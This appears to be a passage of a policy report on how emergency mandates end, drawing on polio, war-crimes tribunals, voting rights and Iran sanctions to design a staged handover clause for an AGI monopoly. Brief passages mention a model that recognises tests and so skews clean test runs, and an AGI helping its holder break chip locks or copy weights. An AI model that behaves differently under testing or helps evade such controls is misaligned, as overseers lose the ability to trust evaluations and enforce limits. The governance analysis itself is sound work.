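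### Polio, three months at a time

WHO declared the international spread of polio an emergency in May 2014. The International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs such declarations, define an emergency as "an extraordinary event" that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. WHO's director-general decides whether an event qualifies after hearing from a committee of outside experts. Temporary recommendations, such as vaccinating travellers before they leave an affected country, lapse after three months unless WHO extends them.

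Under the regulations, such recommendations also may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. For polio, that assembly was in May 2015, and WHO has kept issuing the recommendations for more than eleven years since.

The committee's conclusions follow a formula. At its January 2026 meeting, it unanimously agreed that the risk of international spread still amounted to an emergency, and it advised extending the recommendations for another three months (WHO, 2026). The latest confirmed extension began on 21 August, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026). The evidence behind it included 57 sewage and other environmental samples from Pakistan that had tested positive for wild poliovirus that year, and signs that the virus was still crossing the Afghan border. Vaccinators also couldn't reach about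 250,000 children in one region of Pakistan, mainly because it was too dangerous.

That assessment counted only four wild polio cases in 2026, but the committee warned against treating the decline as proof that vaccination was good enough to eradicate the disease. Sentinel Assam's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) reported 48 cases by 24 October, 42 of them in Afghanistan. If both counts are right, the committee was wise not to rely on the low number.

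Still, eradicating a disease is a much harder test than preventing its international spread, and the target date for eradication has been pushed back repeatedly. In early 2023 the target was the end of that year, according to WHO's *Statement of the thirty-fourth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2023). In the thirty-ninth statement, from July 2024, WHO aimed to certify the eradication of wild polio by 2026, and in the forty-third, from October 2025, by 2027. By May 2026, according to the forty-fifth statement, the aim was to stop transmission that year and certify eradication later.

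The polio emergency may still be necessary despite the missed targets. WHO argues that the virus is still crossing borders and that relaxing too soon could undo decades of work. WHO has also ended other emergencies under the same regulations, including those over Ebola in West Africa in 2016 and COVID-19 in 2023. But it is hard to call an event "extraordinary" after twelve years, and the committee has acknowledged concerns about how long the polio emergency has lasted.

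### A tribunal with a list of names

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia originally had an end condition at least as vague as Taiwan's. When the Security Council created it in May 1993, it gave the tribunal power to try crimes committed between January 1991 and "a date to be determined by the Security Council upon the restoration of peace". The Council never set that date, and the tribunal later charged people with crimes committed during the fighting in Kosovo in 1999 and Macedonia in 2001.

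In 2003 the Council endorsed a completion strategy. The prosecutor was to finish investigations by the end of 2004, and the judges were to finish trials by the end of 2008 and appeals in 2010. To meet these deadlines, the tribunal would concentrate on the most senior suspects and pass other cases to national courts. From 2004 its president and prosecutor had to report their progress to the Council every six months.

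The deadline for investigations was the most important one because it closed the list of people to try. The prosecutor submitted the last indictments for war crimes at the end of 2004, and the total eventually came to 161 people. After that, anyone could count how many still needed a verdict.

The later deadlines slipped, each for an identifiable reason. Two of the accused, Ratko Mladić and Goran Hadžić, avoided arrest until 2011, after the tribunal was due to have closed. The Council asked the tribunal to finish by the end of 2014, but it closed only in December 2017, a few weeks after convicting Mladić of genocide. The tribunal could reasonably argue that it couldn't try people who hadn't been arrested, and that closing on time would have rewarded them for hiding.

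In 2010 the Council had already created a residual body to take over the remaining tasks of this tribunal and the one for Rwanda. Its founding resolution calls for a "small, temporary and efficient structure", as quoted in Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The body was to operate for four years at first, and then for two-year periods unless the Council decided otherwise.

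By December 2025 the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals had accounted for every fugitive from the Rwanda and Yugoslavia tribunals. It was still protecting about 3,200 victims and witnesses and supervising the sentences of 40 convicted people, according to the United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals Head*. These tasks could continue for decades, because a witness may need protection for life and some prisoners are serving life sentences. The mechanism therefore can't close promptly unless someone else takes over its remaining tasks.

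In February 2026, the UN's oversight office found that the UN war crimes mechanism had no clear institution-wide completion strategy, which risked keeping it open longer than was justified, according to Security Council Report. UN News' *Security Council weighs future of UN war crimes mechanism as closure nears* (2026) reports that Russia accused the mechanism of clinging to its functions, and quotes its president, Graciela Gatti Santana, as saying that "durable justice does not conform to clear or finite timelines". She also proposed cutting its staff by nearly 90% and moving its archives and its work for national prosecutors to the UN Secretariat. She wanted judges to keep control of witness protection and early release, which is a more specific defence than her remark about timelines.

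The Council failed to adopt a resolution on the body's future before the latest two-year period ended. The founding resolution included a default for the body's continuation, but states still disagreed about whether it existed. Russia's foreign ministry declared that the mandate had expired on 1 July 2026. Nine states, including the United States, Britain and France, replied in a joint letter of 28 July that the body continues after each review unless the Council decides to close it. They argued that the review had taken place even though it ended without agreement, and the UN Secretariat took the same view.

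### Vague wording or a real danger?

To test whether vague criteria delayed an institution's closure, we can ask whether precise ones would have closed it sooner. In Taiwan they probably would have. The regular shelling of Kinmen stopped at the start of 1979, so a requirement of five years without an attack on the government's territory could have ended the provisions in 1984, seven years before Lee did. But if the provisions could end only once Beijing was no longer able to threaten an invasion, they would still be in force. For polio, requiring one year without a wild case would have made no difference, because the world has never had such a year.

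Letting an institution judge its own success does the most harm when the criteria are vague. Taiwan's presidents could extend the legal state of rebellion without having to prove anything. The polio committee's members are outsiders with no comparable power to protect, yet they have supported every extension, which is evidence that the danger persists. But their main task is to judge whether polio could spread between countries, and the answer could be yes even if calling it an emergency no longer helped. An AGI project that certified its own success would have the same incentives as Taiwan's presidents, and its end condition might be just as hard to measure.

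Adding goals can also postpone an ending, even when there are good reasons to add them. The polio emergency originally concerned wild virus. In 2015 WHO extended its recommendations to outbreaks that begin when the weakened virus in an oral vaccine spreads among unvaccinated people and regains the ability to paralyse them. Ignoring these outbreaks would have been hard to defend, but the emergency could now continue after wild polio has gone, since WHO hopes to stop the main type of vaccine-derived outbreak only by 2028. In Bosnia, the High Representative's office marked Schmidt's departure by calling for constitutional and electoral reforms that satisfy the European court, according to tportal. None of the five objectives mentions such reforms, but the Steering Board could demand them as part of "full compliance" without formally adding an objective.

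Whether a mandate continues by default explains less than one might expect about how long it lasts. The polio recommendations and US national emergencies both need regular renewal, yet both have continued for years. The Yugoslavia tribunal had no expiry date and closed anyway. The default matters most when the people in charge can't agree, as in Bosnia and in the Council's dispute over the residual body. It also let one permanent member keep the sanctions on Iraq in place.

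Identifying who benefits from an emergency is easier than showing that they prolonged it. The residual body's staff had jobs to lose, and Russia's foreign ministry accused the body of using bureaucratic tricks to extend its life. But by the end of 2025 it had made or planned staff cuts of about 70% over six years, which is hard to reconcile with a simple wish to survive. The case against Taiwan's National Assembly is stronger because its members amended the provisions and kept their own seats for decades while the supposed rebellion continued. They gave up those seats under outside pressure. In June 1990 Taiwan's constitutional court ordered everyone who still held a seat from the original mainland elections to leave by the end of 1991, and the government offered them retirement payments.

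## Does a quiet period show that the mandate can end?

Suppose an emergency body has controlled advanced AI for ten years without a catastrophe. That record gives little support either to its leaders, who argue that the mandate is working and must continue, or to its critics, who argue that the danger has passed or was never real.

### Two prevention paradoxes

People sometimes call this difficulty the prevention paradox, but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used that name for a different paradox in 1981. He observed that a measure which greatly benefits a population "offers little to each participating individual", as quoted in *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine*. If ten million people take a pill that prevents one death for every thousand people who take it, the pill saves 10,000 lives, but 999 of every thousand people would have survived without it. People can therefore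 agree that the pill works and still be unsure whether to take it.

The later meaning spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. When precautions kept deaths below the forecasts, some people concluded that the precautions had been unnecessary. Their success had removed the visible evidence that they were needed. This later meaning is central to deciding when to end an emergency mandate, while Rose's has little bearing on it.

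People can use the same lack of evidence to argue that a mandate should never end. They can say that no catastrophe has occurred because the mandate works, so it must continue. If a catastrophe did occur, they could argue for a stronger mandate. This reasoning could also defend a measure that has no effect. Still, sometimes a measure really is preventing harm and needs to continue. Measles, for example, comes back when parents stop vaccinating against a disease they no longer see.

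### What ten quiet years can prove

Bayes' rule shows how far a quiet record should change anyone's mind. Start with even odds that the danger has gone, and assume that if it has, every year will be quiet. Let *s* be the chance that the same years would have been quiet even if the danger persisted. After a quiet period, the probability that the danger has gone is

1 ÷ (1 + *s*)

Suppose that if the danger persists, the mandate prevents disaster in 98% of years. Then *s* for ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, and the probability that the danger has gone rises from 50% to only about 55% after ten quiet years. Sixty quiet years would raise it to 77%, and it would take 146 to reach 95%.

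A better mandate makes the record even less informative. If it prevented disaster in 99.9% of years, ten quiet years would leave the probability that the danger has gone at just over 50%. A critic might believe that the mandate achieves nothing and that a real danger would cause a disaster in 20% of years. Then *s* is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and the same ten years make it 90% likely that the danger has gone. Both calculations are correct, but the two sides disagree about how well the mandate works, and a quiet record can't settle that.

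The paradox can therefore cause a premature handover as easily as an overdue one. Every year, voters would see the mandate delay medicines and impose intrusive inspections, but they would never see the disasters it prevented. Several governments that had stockpiled protective equipment for a pandemic let their stocks shrink after the 2009 influenza pandemic, which was milder than many people had feared. This saved money but left them with less equipment when COVID-19 arrived.

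Another method avoids choosing the starting odds. The highest yearly risk *r* that *n* quiet years can't exclude at 95% confidence is the one that would make such a run only 5% likely:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Ten quiet years exclude only yearly risks above about 26%, and sixty exclude those above about 5%. For longer records of *n* years, this limit is close to 3 ÷ *n*, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without a disaster, and wanted doctors to remember it whenever someone reported a complication rate of zero.

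A certifier can't gather evidence faster the way a surgeon can by operating on more patients, because each year adds only one year of data. Ruling out an annual hazard above 0.01%, the level that keeps the risk over a century to about 1%, would take about 30,000 quiet years. Even that record would be evidence only about the hazard while the mandate is in force, not after a handover.

The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. Ten quiet years can't rule out a yearly risk of 26%, but they don't show that the risk is that high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose four kinds of AI catastrophe have all failed to occur for ten years. Calculating a 26% bound for each and combining them would give a yearly risk of about 70%. But the world has also gone ten years without any of the four, so the correct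 bound on the yearly risk of at least one of them is still 26%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian estimate that uses everything known about the danger, because starting assumptions meant to be neutral can produce conflicting estimates. After ten quiet years, for example, two common assumptions of this kind give average estimates of 8.3% and 4.5% for the yearly risk. Whichever formula they used, certifiers would have to defend their view of how dangerous AI is.

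Clean test runs have the same limits as quiet years, though they are much quicker to collect. If a model has no failures in 1,000 test runs, the rule of three excludes a failure rate above about 0.3% per run. If it performs a million tasks a day, it could still fail about 3,000 times a day. Excluding a failure rate above one per million would take about three million clean runs.

These figures assume that the test runs are a fair sample of the model's later work, which they may not be if the model recognises tests.

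### The umbrella in the rainstorm

American judges had to decide whether a good record under a temporary voting rights safeguard meant that the safeguard was no longer justified. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required places with a history of racial discrimination to get federal approval before changing their election rules, a process called preclearance. Congress set the requirement to expire after five years but renewed it four times. The last renewal, in 2006, was for 25 years and passed 390 to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate.

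In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the US Supreme Court effectively ended preclearance by a vote of five to four. It struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval, because the formula relied on voting tests and turnout from the 1960s and early 1970s. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "current burdens" had to be justified by "current needs". By 2012, Black turnout was higher than white turnout in five of the six states the law originally covered.

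Roberts accepted that the law was largely responsible for this progress and that some discrimination remained. But he objected that the law's defenders could credit deterrence however clean a state's record became, which could protect the law from scrutiny forever. The ruling also relied on the principle that the federal government should treat states equally, so the justices' disagreement was not only about evidence. Congress could write a new formula but has not, and preclearance remains suspended.

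In her dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that preclearance was itself one of the current conditions. Ending it because it had worked, she wrote, was "like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". She also described a "catch-22" for Congress: if the law worked, opponents could cite the lack of discrimination as a reason to end it, and if it failed, they could argue that nobody should renew a failure. The opponents' argument mirrors the one Roberts objected to, so each side accused the other of using an argument that no record could defeat.

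Ginsburg had evidence besides the absence of harm. Between 1982 and 2006, federal objections had blocked more than 700 voting changes as discriminatory, and officials had altered or withdrawn over 800 more. In 2001, for example, the mayor and all-white board of Kilmichael, Mississippi, cancelled an election after an unprecedented number of Black candidates came forward. The Justice Department required the town to hold the election, and voters chose its first Black mayor. Cases like these show that the threat of discrimination persisted, at least in some places.

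### What happened when the safeguard ended

Within a day of the ruling, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that federal review had blocked. Researchers have since disagreed about how much the end of preclearance affected voting. They generally compare voting before and after 2013 in places that had needed federal approval and places that hadn't, so that national trends don't distort the result. Three such studies are *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2025), *Disparate Racial Impacts of Shelby County v. Holder on Voter Turnout* (Billings, Braun and colleagues, 2022), and *How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap* (Morris and Miller, 2025).

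| Study | Latest election | Comparison | Finding for formerly covered places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komisarchik and White | 2020 | Registration and turnout, by county | No significant widening of the gaps between white voters and Black or Hispanic voters |
| Billings and colleagues | 2018 | Turnout among registered voters, by census block | Black turnout fell by about 1 percentage point relative to white turnout |
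| Morris and Miller | 2022 | Turnout by race, by county | The gap between white and nonwhite turnout grew twice as fast as elsewhere from 2012 to 2022 |

The studies measure different things over different periods, which may explain part of the disagreement. Billings and colleagues study only registered voters, so they miss people who were removed from the rolls or never registered. They also suggest that anger at new restrictions may have temporarily raised turnout. If so, the harm would grow as the anger faded, and the study with the latest data would find the largest effect. But Komisarchik and White found only limited evidence of such mobilisation. They think turnout held up mainly because states and counties changed relatively little, though they caution that more effective restrictions could follow.

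The choice of indicator also affected the original decision. Votebeat (2024) reports that Morris and his colleague studied the turnout gap because Roberts had relied on it. The Brennan Center criticises the Court for citing turnout from 2008 and 2012, when Barack Obama was a candidate and the gap was unusually narrow. The gap has since widened almost everywhere, including in places that never needed preclearance, so the 2013 ruling can't have caused all of the increase.

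In 2013 the Supreme Court stressed that another part of the law, a permanent nationwide ban on discrimination, would remain. In April 2026 it narrowed that ban too, by six votes to three, in a dispute over Louisiana's congressional map. It cited "vast social change", particularly in the South. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent called what was left of the ban "all but dead-letter", as quoted in CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down Louisiana congressional map, narrowing Voting Rights Act*. She thought only Congress had the right to say the law was no longer needed, according to The Washington Times (2026). Anyone who ends an emergency power because permanent safeguards will remain should therefore ask whether the same good record could later justify weakening those safeguards too.

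### Learning without a catastrophe

The most direct way to learn whether a mandate is still needed is to suspend it and see what happens. The United States in effect did this with preclearance. More than a decade later, with data from thousands of counties, researchers still disagree about the result. Congress could at least restore preclearance, although doing so would not give people back the votes they had lost.

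The experiment is far worse when the catastrophe is irreversible. By the formula above, raising the probability that the danger has gone from 50% to 95% requires an *s* of about 5%. This means that if the danger persisted, the trial would have to end in disaster about 95% of the time. Since there is a 50% chance that the danger persists, the overall chance of disaster is about 47%. A safer trial would provide less evidence, so as long as catastrophe is the only outcome that counts as evidence, nobody can learn much from a quiet trial without having taken a large risk.

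Certifiers therefore need evidence from lesser events. Near misses, such as a secret training run that inspectors stop in time, should be much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a persisting danger would have a 30% chance of producing a serious near miss each year. Ten years without one would then raise the probability that the danger is over from 50% to about 97%, compared with 55% if the certifier counted only catastrophes. But if inspectors would notice only half of the near misses, the probability would rise to just 84%, so the strength of the evidence depends on the quality of the search as well as the length of the record.

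The voting cases give some evidence that near misses can predict harm. Morris and Miller found that ending preclearance had especially large effects in counties where the Justice Department had previously blocked a change. But a decline in near misses is harder to interpret. According to Ginsburg, the department made 626 objections between 1982 and 2004, or about 27 a year. Komisarchik and White cite a count of 76 between 2000 and 2012, or about six a year. Local officials may have become fairer, or they may have learned which proposals federal lawyers would reject.

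An AI mandate could deter violators in the same way, so a lack of near misses wouldn't prove that nobody would attempt a violation after the mandate ended. The founders would also need to define a near miss in advance. Otherwise, a body that wanted to keep its powers could count every odd log entry as a near miss, and one under pressure to close could dismiss an attack like the one on Hugging Face as a testing accident.

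Supervised attacks can test defences without waiting for someone to attempt a violation. If defenders stop all of 60 realistic, independent attacks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate per attack. The tests could take months, whereas getting the same bound on the yearly risk would take 60 quiet years. However, the tests only measure how often defences fail against attacks of that kind, not how often real attackers would try or whether they would think of something better.

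Comparing places can also help, if they are similar and what happens in one doesn't affect the others. Ginsburg cited a study of successful lawsuits under the nationwide ban on discrimination. Places that needed preclearance had less than a quarter of the population but 56% of the successful suits, nearly four times the rate elsewhere. So the danger was greater there even with the extra safeguard in force.

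The year 2000 computer bug is a more awkward comparison. Some countries spent heavily to keep old software from misreading the date, while Italy and South Korea did much less, and little went wrong in any of them. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but Italy and South Korea also benefited from repairs that software companies had made for everyone. Similarly, a country without strict AI controls might have a quiet decade because its neighbours were tracking the chips, and a rogue system released there would also put other countries at risk.

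Relaxing the mandate in part lets certifiers compare conditions before and after a small change while most safeguards remain. The Voting Rights Act allowed a place to leave preclearance after ten years of compliance, and nearly 200 did so. Courts could also impose preclearance on new places that broke the rules. An AI body could similarly license a few developers, or raise a limit on training runs by one step, and then watch for near misses before going further. A law could use the same approach to release the body's powers in stages.

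The trial would have to begin with powers the body could take back, such as licensing and training limits, rather than secrecy. Small steps are informative only if the danger grows gradually enough to give some warning. If the danger appears suddenly above a certain level of capability, the next increase could be fatal even after ten safe ones.

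## How could an end clause guard against ending too early and too late?

Unless it brings better evidence, any change to an end clause that makes a premature handover less likely also makes an overdue one more likely. Drafters therefore have to decide how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce the other. A simple rule is to hand over when

*p* × *L* < *C*

where *p* is the probability that the danger persists, *L* is the loss from a premature handover if it does, and *C* is the loss from keeping the mandate until the next review. *C* includes delayed medicines, intrusive inspections and the chance that someone abuses the power. *L* should include only harm that waiting could avoid. If *L* is 100 and *C* is 3, the body should hand over once *p* falls below 3%. Ten quiet years, in the earlier example, would leave *p* at about 45%, which is far too high. Ten years without a near miss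 would bring it down to about 2.7%, which is just low enough.

The threshold depends on values as much as on evidence. If *C* is 20, the body should hand over once *p* is below 20%. If the body counts the loss of all future generations and sets *L* at a million, *p* has to fall below 0.0003%, and no certifier could ever show that *p* was that low.

A body that gains from the mandate will tend to understate *C*. Suppose each extra year of monopoly carries a 2% chance that its holder becomes a permanent dictator, a loss of 80 on the same scale. That risk accounts for 1.6 of *C*'s total of 3. A holder that trusts itself will leave it out, which lowers its threshold from 3% to 1.4%. A government that expects to win the race after a handover has reason to err in the other direction, by understating *L*. Both biases are further reasons for members to agree on the threshold before anyone estimates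 *p*.

### All, any or weighted

Certifiers would have to base their estimate of *p* on several conditions, and the rule for combining these matters a great deal. Assume that there are four conditions, and that a certifier recognises each with probability 0.8 when it truly holds and wrongly certifies it with probability 0.05 when it doesn't. If these judgments are independent, the chances that the mandate ends are:

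| Rule | All four hold | Only three hold | None holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four certified | 41% | 2.6% | Under 0.001% |
| Any three certified | 82% | 53% | 0.05% |
| Any one certified | 99.8% | 99% | 19% |
| One essential condition and any two others certified | 72% | 4.5% if the essential one is missing, 52% if another is | 0.04% |

The "all of" rule blocks a safe handover 59% of the time, and a fifth condition would raise that to 67%. Repeated reviews help if the certifier's mistakes are independent, since three attempts would give a 79% chance of approving a safe handover. But some obstacles recur at every review, as Iraq's missing bomb records did. Repeated reviews also increase the risk of ending the mandate too early. If one condition is never met, ten yearly reviews give a 23% chance of mistakenly certifying all four at least once.

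An "any of" rule is no safer for conditions than for certifiers. A compromise that requires any three conditions still ends the mandate more than half the time when one condition is missing, even if the missing one matters most.

A weighted rule can guard against ending the mandate too early or too late. The essential condition might count for three points and the others for one each, with a pass mark of five. The mandate then can't end without the essential condition, but it can end without one of the others. This works only if the drafters know which condition is essential, and the essential condition depends on which power the clause would end. For example, inspectors' ability to stop a hidden project matters most for ending a monopoly, but it doesn't help once somebody has published a dangerous model.

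### Releasing one power at a time

In a staged handover, the decision rule sets a separate condition for each power, and the body first gives up the power that is least dangerous to release. Letting one outside developer train a slightly larger model, on chips that inspectors can switch off, might have an *L* of 10 and a *C* of 1, so the body could allow it once *p* was below 10%. Letting the strongest model be published might have an *L* of 100 and the same *C*, so the threshold would be 1%.

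Staging also makes it easier for a reluctant holder to concede something. The drawback is that *C* falls as the mandate becomes less burdensome. Once licensed developers supply most of the medicines, the loss from keeping the remaining powers might drop from 3 to 0.5, which would also lower the threshold for releasing them. The final powers could be the hardest to end because few people would still mind them.

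### Snapback and the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran combined stages, dates and inspectors' findings. According to *Annex V*, the timetable published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), UN sanctions would first end when the IAEA verified that Iran had taken listed physical steps, such as limiting its centrifuges. More restrictions would end on "Transition Day", eight years after the deal took effect, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful use. After ten years, the Security Council would close the matter, provided that nobody had restored the old sanctions.

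The early finding gave Iran a reason to cooperate, and the date protected it from inspectors who might never be satisfied. But restrictions could end on the date alone, without the finding. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran had been breaching it since July 2019, and the IAEA had not reached its conclusion when Transition Day arrived on 18 October 2023, as USIP's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* recounts. UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme still lapsed on schedule, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Missile Sanctions on Iran Expire*.

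Britain, however, kept its own restrictions, citing Iran's non-compliance (FCDO, *UK Statement on Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPoA) Transition Day*, 2023), and the EU did the same. The UN measures could lapse automatically, but the British and European ones remained until governments removed them. Keeping them was a defensible response to Iran's breaches, but a mandate holder could keep its power in the same way for weaker reasons. Founders who want a power to end on a date should make it lapse automatically instead of relying on the holder's promise to give it up.

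The deal also let its participants restore UN sanctions through a procedure called snapback. Under Resolution 2231 (UN, 2015), any participant could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on continuing the sanctions relief. If nobody proposed such a vote within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the proposal failed, the old sanctions returned, so any permanent member could bring them back by vetoing the proposal.

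Britain, France and Germany began the procedure in August 2025. The Council failed to continue the sanctions relief on 19 September. A week later it rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief by six months, by nine votes to four with two abstentions, according to the UN. The UN's *10168th Meeting (PM)* reports the Secretariat's position that the sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the Council's ten-year deadline would have ended them permanently.

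Russia and China deny that this happened. According to a UN summary of a March 2026 debate, Russia argued that the three European countries had lost the right to use snapback by violating the deal themselves. France replied that it had never violated the deal. A similar dispute arose in 2020, when the United States tried to use snapback two years after leaving the deal. It argued that it still could because the resolution listed it as a participant, but most of the Council disagreed. The resolution did not specify who should settle such questions.

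The Secretariat holds that snapback legally restored the sanctions, but snapback did not restore the cooperation needed to enforce them. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the committee overseeing the sanctions had no chair and could not work. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the panel of experts that was supposed to monitor the sanctions.

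The sanctions also did not undo what Iran had done in the meantime. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%. Inspectors have had no access to key sites since the bombing, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*, so nobody outside Iran can be sure where that uranium is. Iran had also warned in 2015 that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments.

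Snapback still restored sanctions without giving Russia and China the veto they would have had in an ordinary vote. In October 2026 the Council discussed Iran's non-compliance again, after the IAEA's board had referred it there. NDTV describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions.

### What could an AI body take back?

An AI treaty could copy snapback, but the 30-day wait would be too long. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could reach the halt treaties' training limit in under three hours, so inspectors would have to suspend a licence first and let governments vote afterwards. The treaty would also need to cover work done before the suspension. Resolution 2231 protected contracts that companies had signed with Iran before the sanctions returned, if the work was consistent with the UN's rules. A similar protection for AI developers could let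 them keep dangerous models trained lawfully, so each licence would have to require them to surrender their models on demand.

Nobody can take back model weights once they are public. Chip controls could limit who runs a large model, but perhaps not enough. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. *If Anyone Builds It* would leave clusters of that size unmonitored.

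Forethought would require the same two-thirds majority to release a model's weights as to deploy the model. Releasing weights should be harder to approve because it can't be undone, whereas the project could switch off a deployed model the next day if it had kept the weights to itself.

The body could partly recover a lost monopoly by revoking licences and disabling every chip within its reach, but rival developers would still know the methods and might have hidden copies of their models. The restored monopoly would therefore offer less protection than the original, and *L* should include that difference.

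### A sample clause

The clause below is only illustrative, and all its numbers are placeholders. It assumes a joint project with nine founding members, as in Forethought's proposal. The last column gives the highest acceptable probability that the danger would persist after each release.

| Stage | Power released | Indicator | Highest *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to five outside developers receive licences, using chips that inspectors can switch off | Inspectors stop at least 92 of 93 surprise trial violations within the expected breakout time | 10% |
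| 2 | The monopoly ends, and any developer may apply for a licence | Stage 1 runs for two years without a serious near miss; defences hold for three generations of AI when a supervised team of attackers gets each one after four months | 3% |
| 3 | The project may publish methods or weights, one release at a time | Defences hold against a supervised team that has the same methods or weights | 1% |

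1. A stage opens only after an expert panel finds that the indicator has been satisfied and that *p* is below the limit.
2. The founder with the most votes appoints three of the nine panellists, the other founders appoint three, and states outside the project appoint three. Panellists serve a single nine-year term, and three leave every three years. Six must agree on a finding. Anyone who refuses must name the missing evidence.
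3. The panel reviews the next stage every two years, and within 90 days if any three founders ask.
4. After a finding, the stage opens in 60 days unless five founders vote to delay it for a year. A second delay needs six votes, a third needs seven, and every later one needs eight.
5. Without a finding, the stage stays closed. The exception is stage 1, which opens if five panellists support it at two reviews in a row.
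6. After a serious near miss, inspectors may suspend any licence at once. Unless six founders vote within 30 days to continue licensing, the monopoly returns for a year, and the panel then reviews it.
7. At stage 2, a residual body with no right to build AI takes over inspections and enforcement. It also holds the project's strongest systems, and may run them only for tasks that six founders approve. It may not add to its own duties, and every five years it must propose which ones to end.
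8. Eight founders may amend this clause. An amendment takes effect after a year.

The founders would also have to define "serious near miss" in an annex and decide in advance who may judge disputes over a suspension.

Requiring inspectors to succeed in 92 of 93 independent trials, instead of the 60 out of 60 described earlier, makes an overdue handover less likely without making a premature one more likely. Both results support the same 5% limit on the failure rate. But inspectors who really catch 99% of violations would fail the 60-trial test 45% of the time, and the 93-trial test 24% of the time.

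### Three scenarios

Suppose first that the danger has passed, but the United States, which holds the most votes, wants to keep the monopoly. It can't do so by refusing to call a vote, because the panel starts its own reviews and a finding takes effect by default. To delay stage 2 for a year, it would need the support of four other founders, and eventually seven.

The panel is the weaker point. If each of the nine panellists had an independent 80% chance of recognising that the danger had gone, the required six would agree at 91% of reviews. If the three American appointees always refused, the other six would all have to agree, and the chance would fall to 26%. Requiring only five panellists to agree would raise it to 66%. The duty to name missing evidence would reveal when a refusal had no basis, but the refusal would still count.

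In the opposite case, the danger persists but the public is impatient. The panel puts *p* for stage 2 at 20%, while most of the founding governments have promised voters an end to the monopoly. These governments can't open the stage without a finding, and changing the clause would require the agreement of eight founders and a year's wait. They could try to appoint friendlier panellists, but that would take several years.

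That protection also depends on how many panellists must agree. Suppose the three appointees from outside states always vote to end the monopoly, and each of the others has a 5% chance of wrongly agreeing. If six votes are required, the chance of a false finding is about 0.2%. If five are required, it is 3.3%. Lowering the requirement to five therefore helps against a reluctant holder but makes a premature handover about fifteen times as likely.

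The voters may also be right. If the monopoly is delaying cures or its leaders are abusing their power, *C* might be 25 rather than the 3 the founders assumed. A handover at 20% would then be the right decision under the founders' own rule, and the clause would obstruct it.

If the certifiers are divided, the clause can open stage 1 while keeping stage 2 closed. Suppose five panellists put *p* at 2% for both stages and four put it at 12%. Both stages fail the first review, but stage 1 opens if a second review gives the same result. A few developers could then work under close inspection, and the outcome might help settle the disagreement. But if the four pessimists think the first licensed run could be catastrophic, founders who take them seriously should delete the exception that lets stage 1 open after a second review.

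### A holder strong enough to ignore the clause

The United States might also accept the panel's finding as valid and still keep its powers. By then it could have the world's strongest AI systems on its territory, and no vote would force it to give them up.

Forethought's partial answer is to put half of the project's computing power outside the United States, with kill switches and divided weights. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests other ways to stop countries from leaving a halt, and these could also work against a holder that refused to give up its mandate. Manufacturers could build locks into new chips that disable them unless several countries keep approving their use. The project could also put important equipment in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it. The locks are more promising because the holder would lose its computing power if its partners did nothing.

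An AGI would be very good at helping its holder break such locks, though. Dividing the encrypted weights protects them in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the building might copy them then. Engineers would need hardware that hides the weights even from its operators. The partners might also hesitate to shut down systems that their hospitals relied on.

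The AI itself could be another safeguard. Forethought wants rules that prevent the project's systems from being loyal to any single country or person. A system without such loyalties might refuse to help the holder defy a lawful handover. The partners could rely on this only if they could verify the system's loyalties, and verifying alignment is still an unsolved problem. They would also have to stop the holder from retraining the system.

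Any of these protections would have to be working before AGI arrived, while the partners could still withhold chipmaking equipment to insist on them.
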